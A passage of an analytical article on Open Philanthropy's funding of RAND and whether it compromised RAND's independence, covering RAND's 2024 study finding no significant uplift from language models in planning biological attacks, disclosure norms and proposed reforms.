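RAND then tested the idea in an exercise. Teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were. RAND published the results in January 2024 and reported no statistically significant difference between the plans made with a model and those made without one. The models produced some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet.

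Alstott's statement and the result can both be true if "assisting" means only that a model gives a would-be attacker useful information, as a library also does. But senators were likely to understand him to mean that AI had already made such attacks easier, and the study did not support that. He also predicted that later models would lower the barriers further, which a test of models available in 2023 could not settle.

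The study could also have missed a real effect. Each team in such an exercise needs weeks of skilled work, so researchers can include only a few. If four teams used the internet alone and eight also had a model, a benefit would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. A standard deviation is the typical spread in scores between similar teams, and a benefit that large would put the average team with a model ahead of about 97 per cent of the teams without one. A smaller benefit could go undetected and still be dangerous.

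RAND's publication of the result is relevant to its independence because the result weakened a warning that a senior RAND researcher had given Congress four months earlier, and critics of the order could use it. If RAND had been willing to suppress inconvenient findings for its donors, this would have been an obvious one to suppress.

This is only one result, and nobody outside RAND knows whether other studies with awkward findings went unpublished. A list of every AI study that RAND began with donors' money, with the outcome of each, would be much better evidence. By January 2024, RAND also had a reason to publish a cautious result, because doing so was a good answer to the members of Congress who had criticised the quality of its work on this subject and to the press, which was questioning its independence.

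Open Philanthropy may not have disliked the finding. A funder that wants to prevent catastrophes needs to know which dangers are real, and Karnofsky had warned against premature regulation in 2016. The study is weaker evidence of independence than a tobacco-funded study that finds smoking causes cancer, because Open Philanthropy had no product to protect.

The result also doesn't show who chose the question. RAND might have had the same researchers study bias in hiring software instead. A donor can influence a think tank's agenda by paying for work on one danger, even if it accepts whatever the researchers find. Because the finding came from published research, which goes through RAND's review, it is much weaker evidence about private advice on a draft order.

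### Was a public listing enough?

Critics of think-tank funding argue that disclosure should reach the person taking the advice. A web page does little to inform a senator who has ten minutes to read a witness's statement, or a Commerce Department official who receives a draft without knowing that RAND helped write it. Responsible Statecraft compares think-tank disclosure with that in medicine, where researchers disclose drug companies' funding at the conference or in the journal where they present their work.

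The argument is weaker for the officials who were closest to the order. Ben Buchanan, for example, had worked at CSET and already knew who Open Philanthropy was. Departments that reviewed the text later may have known much less. The public was in an even worse position, because RAND had not announced its part in the drafting. A careful reader in November 2023 could have learned that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to RAND, but had no reason to connect that with the order.

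Defenders can fairly say that nobody hid the gifts. RAND had acknowledged the donor before the June hearing, Open Philanthropy described the gifts on its website, and within weeks of the signing reporters knew roughly how much it had given. Many think tanks would have disclosed nothing. Defenders can add that labeling an argument by its funder invites readers to dismiss it without considering whether it is right. The 10^26 threshold would have been just as sensible or arbitrary if RAND had developed it on an Air Force contract.

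That last point holds for arguments that a reader can check, but it is less persuasive for technical judgements that officials have to take on trust, such as Alstott's statement about biological attacks. When a witness gives no source, a listener has to rely more on his expertise and independence, so the funding becomes more relevant.

The Quincy brief gives examples of donor control. In 2016, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for a private report on an arms-control arrangement that obstructed the United Arab Emirates' plans to import drones. The think tank's chief executive sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. In another case, the Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some smaller changes but kept her main argument.

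Leaked emails revealed these dealings, which a donor list would not have done. No comparable message between Open Philanthropy and RAND has surfaced, despite several years of hostile attention from Congress and the press. That is some evidence that none exists, but the Emirati emails were not public either until someone leaked them.

A funder can also influence a recipient without telling it anything. The Quincy brief cites interviews by two scholars, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, with think-tank staff and grant managers in nuclear policy. One grant manager told them that a recipient knows it might lose its funding next time if it is "very disloyal". Open Philanthropy's series of separate gifts could have created the same pressure at RAND. The interviews show that people in a neighbouring field feel this pressure, but not that Matheny or his researchers did.

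The proposed reforms would have changed little in this case. The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make policy nonprofits name every corporate, American government and foreign government donor of more than $10,000. This rule would not cover foundations, so RAND could still have omitted Open Philanthropy. Responsible Statecraft goes further and suggests that the House ask witnesses about private funding related to the hearing. If the form had included that question and had not exempted witnesses who speak for themselves, Matheny would probably have had to name Open Philanthropy in June 2023. RAND could still have sent the White House a draft four months later without naming any funders.
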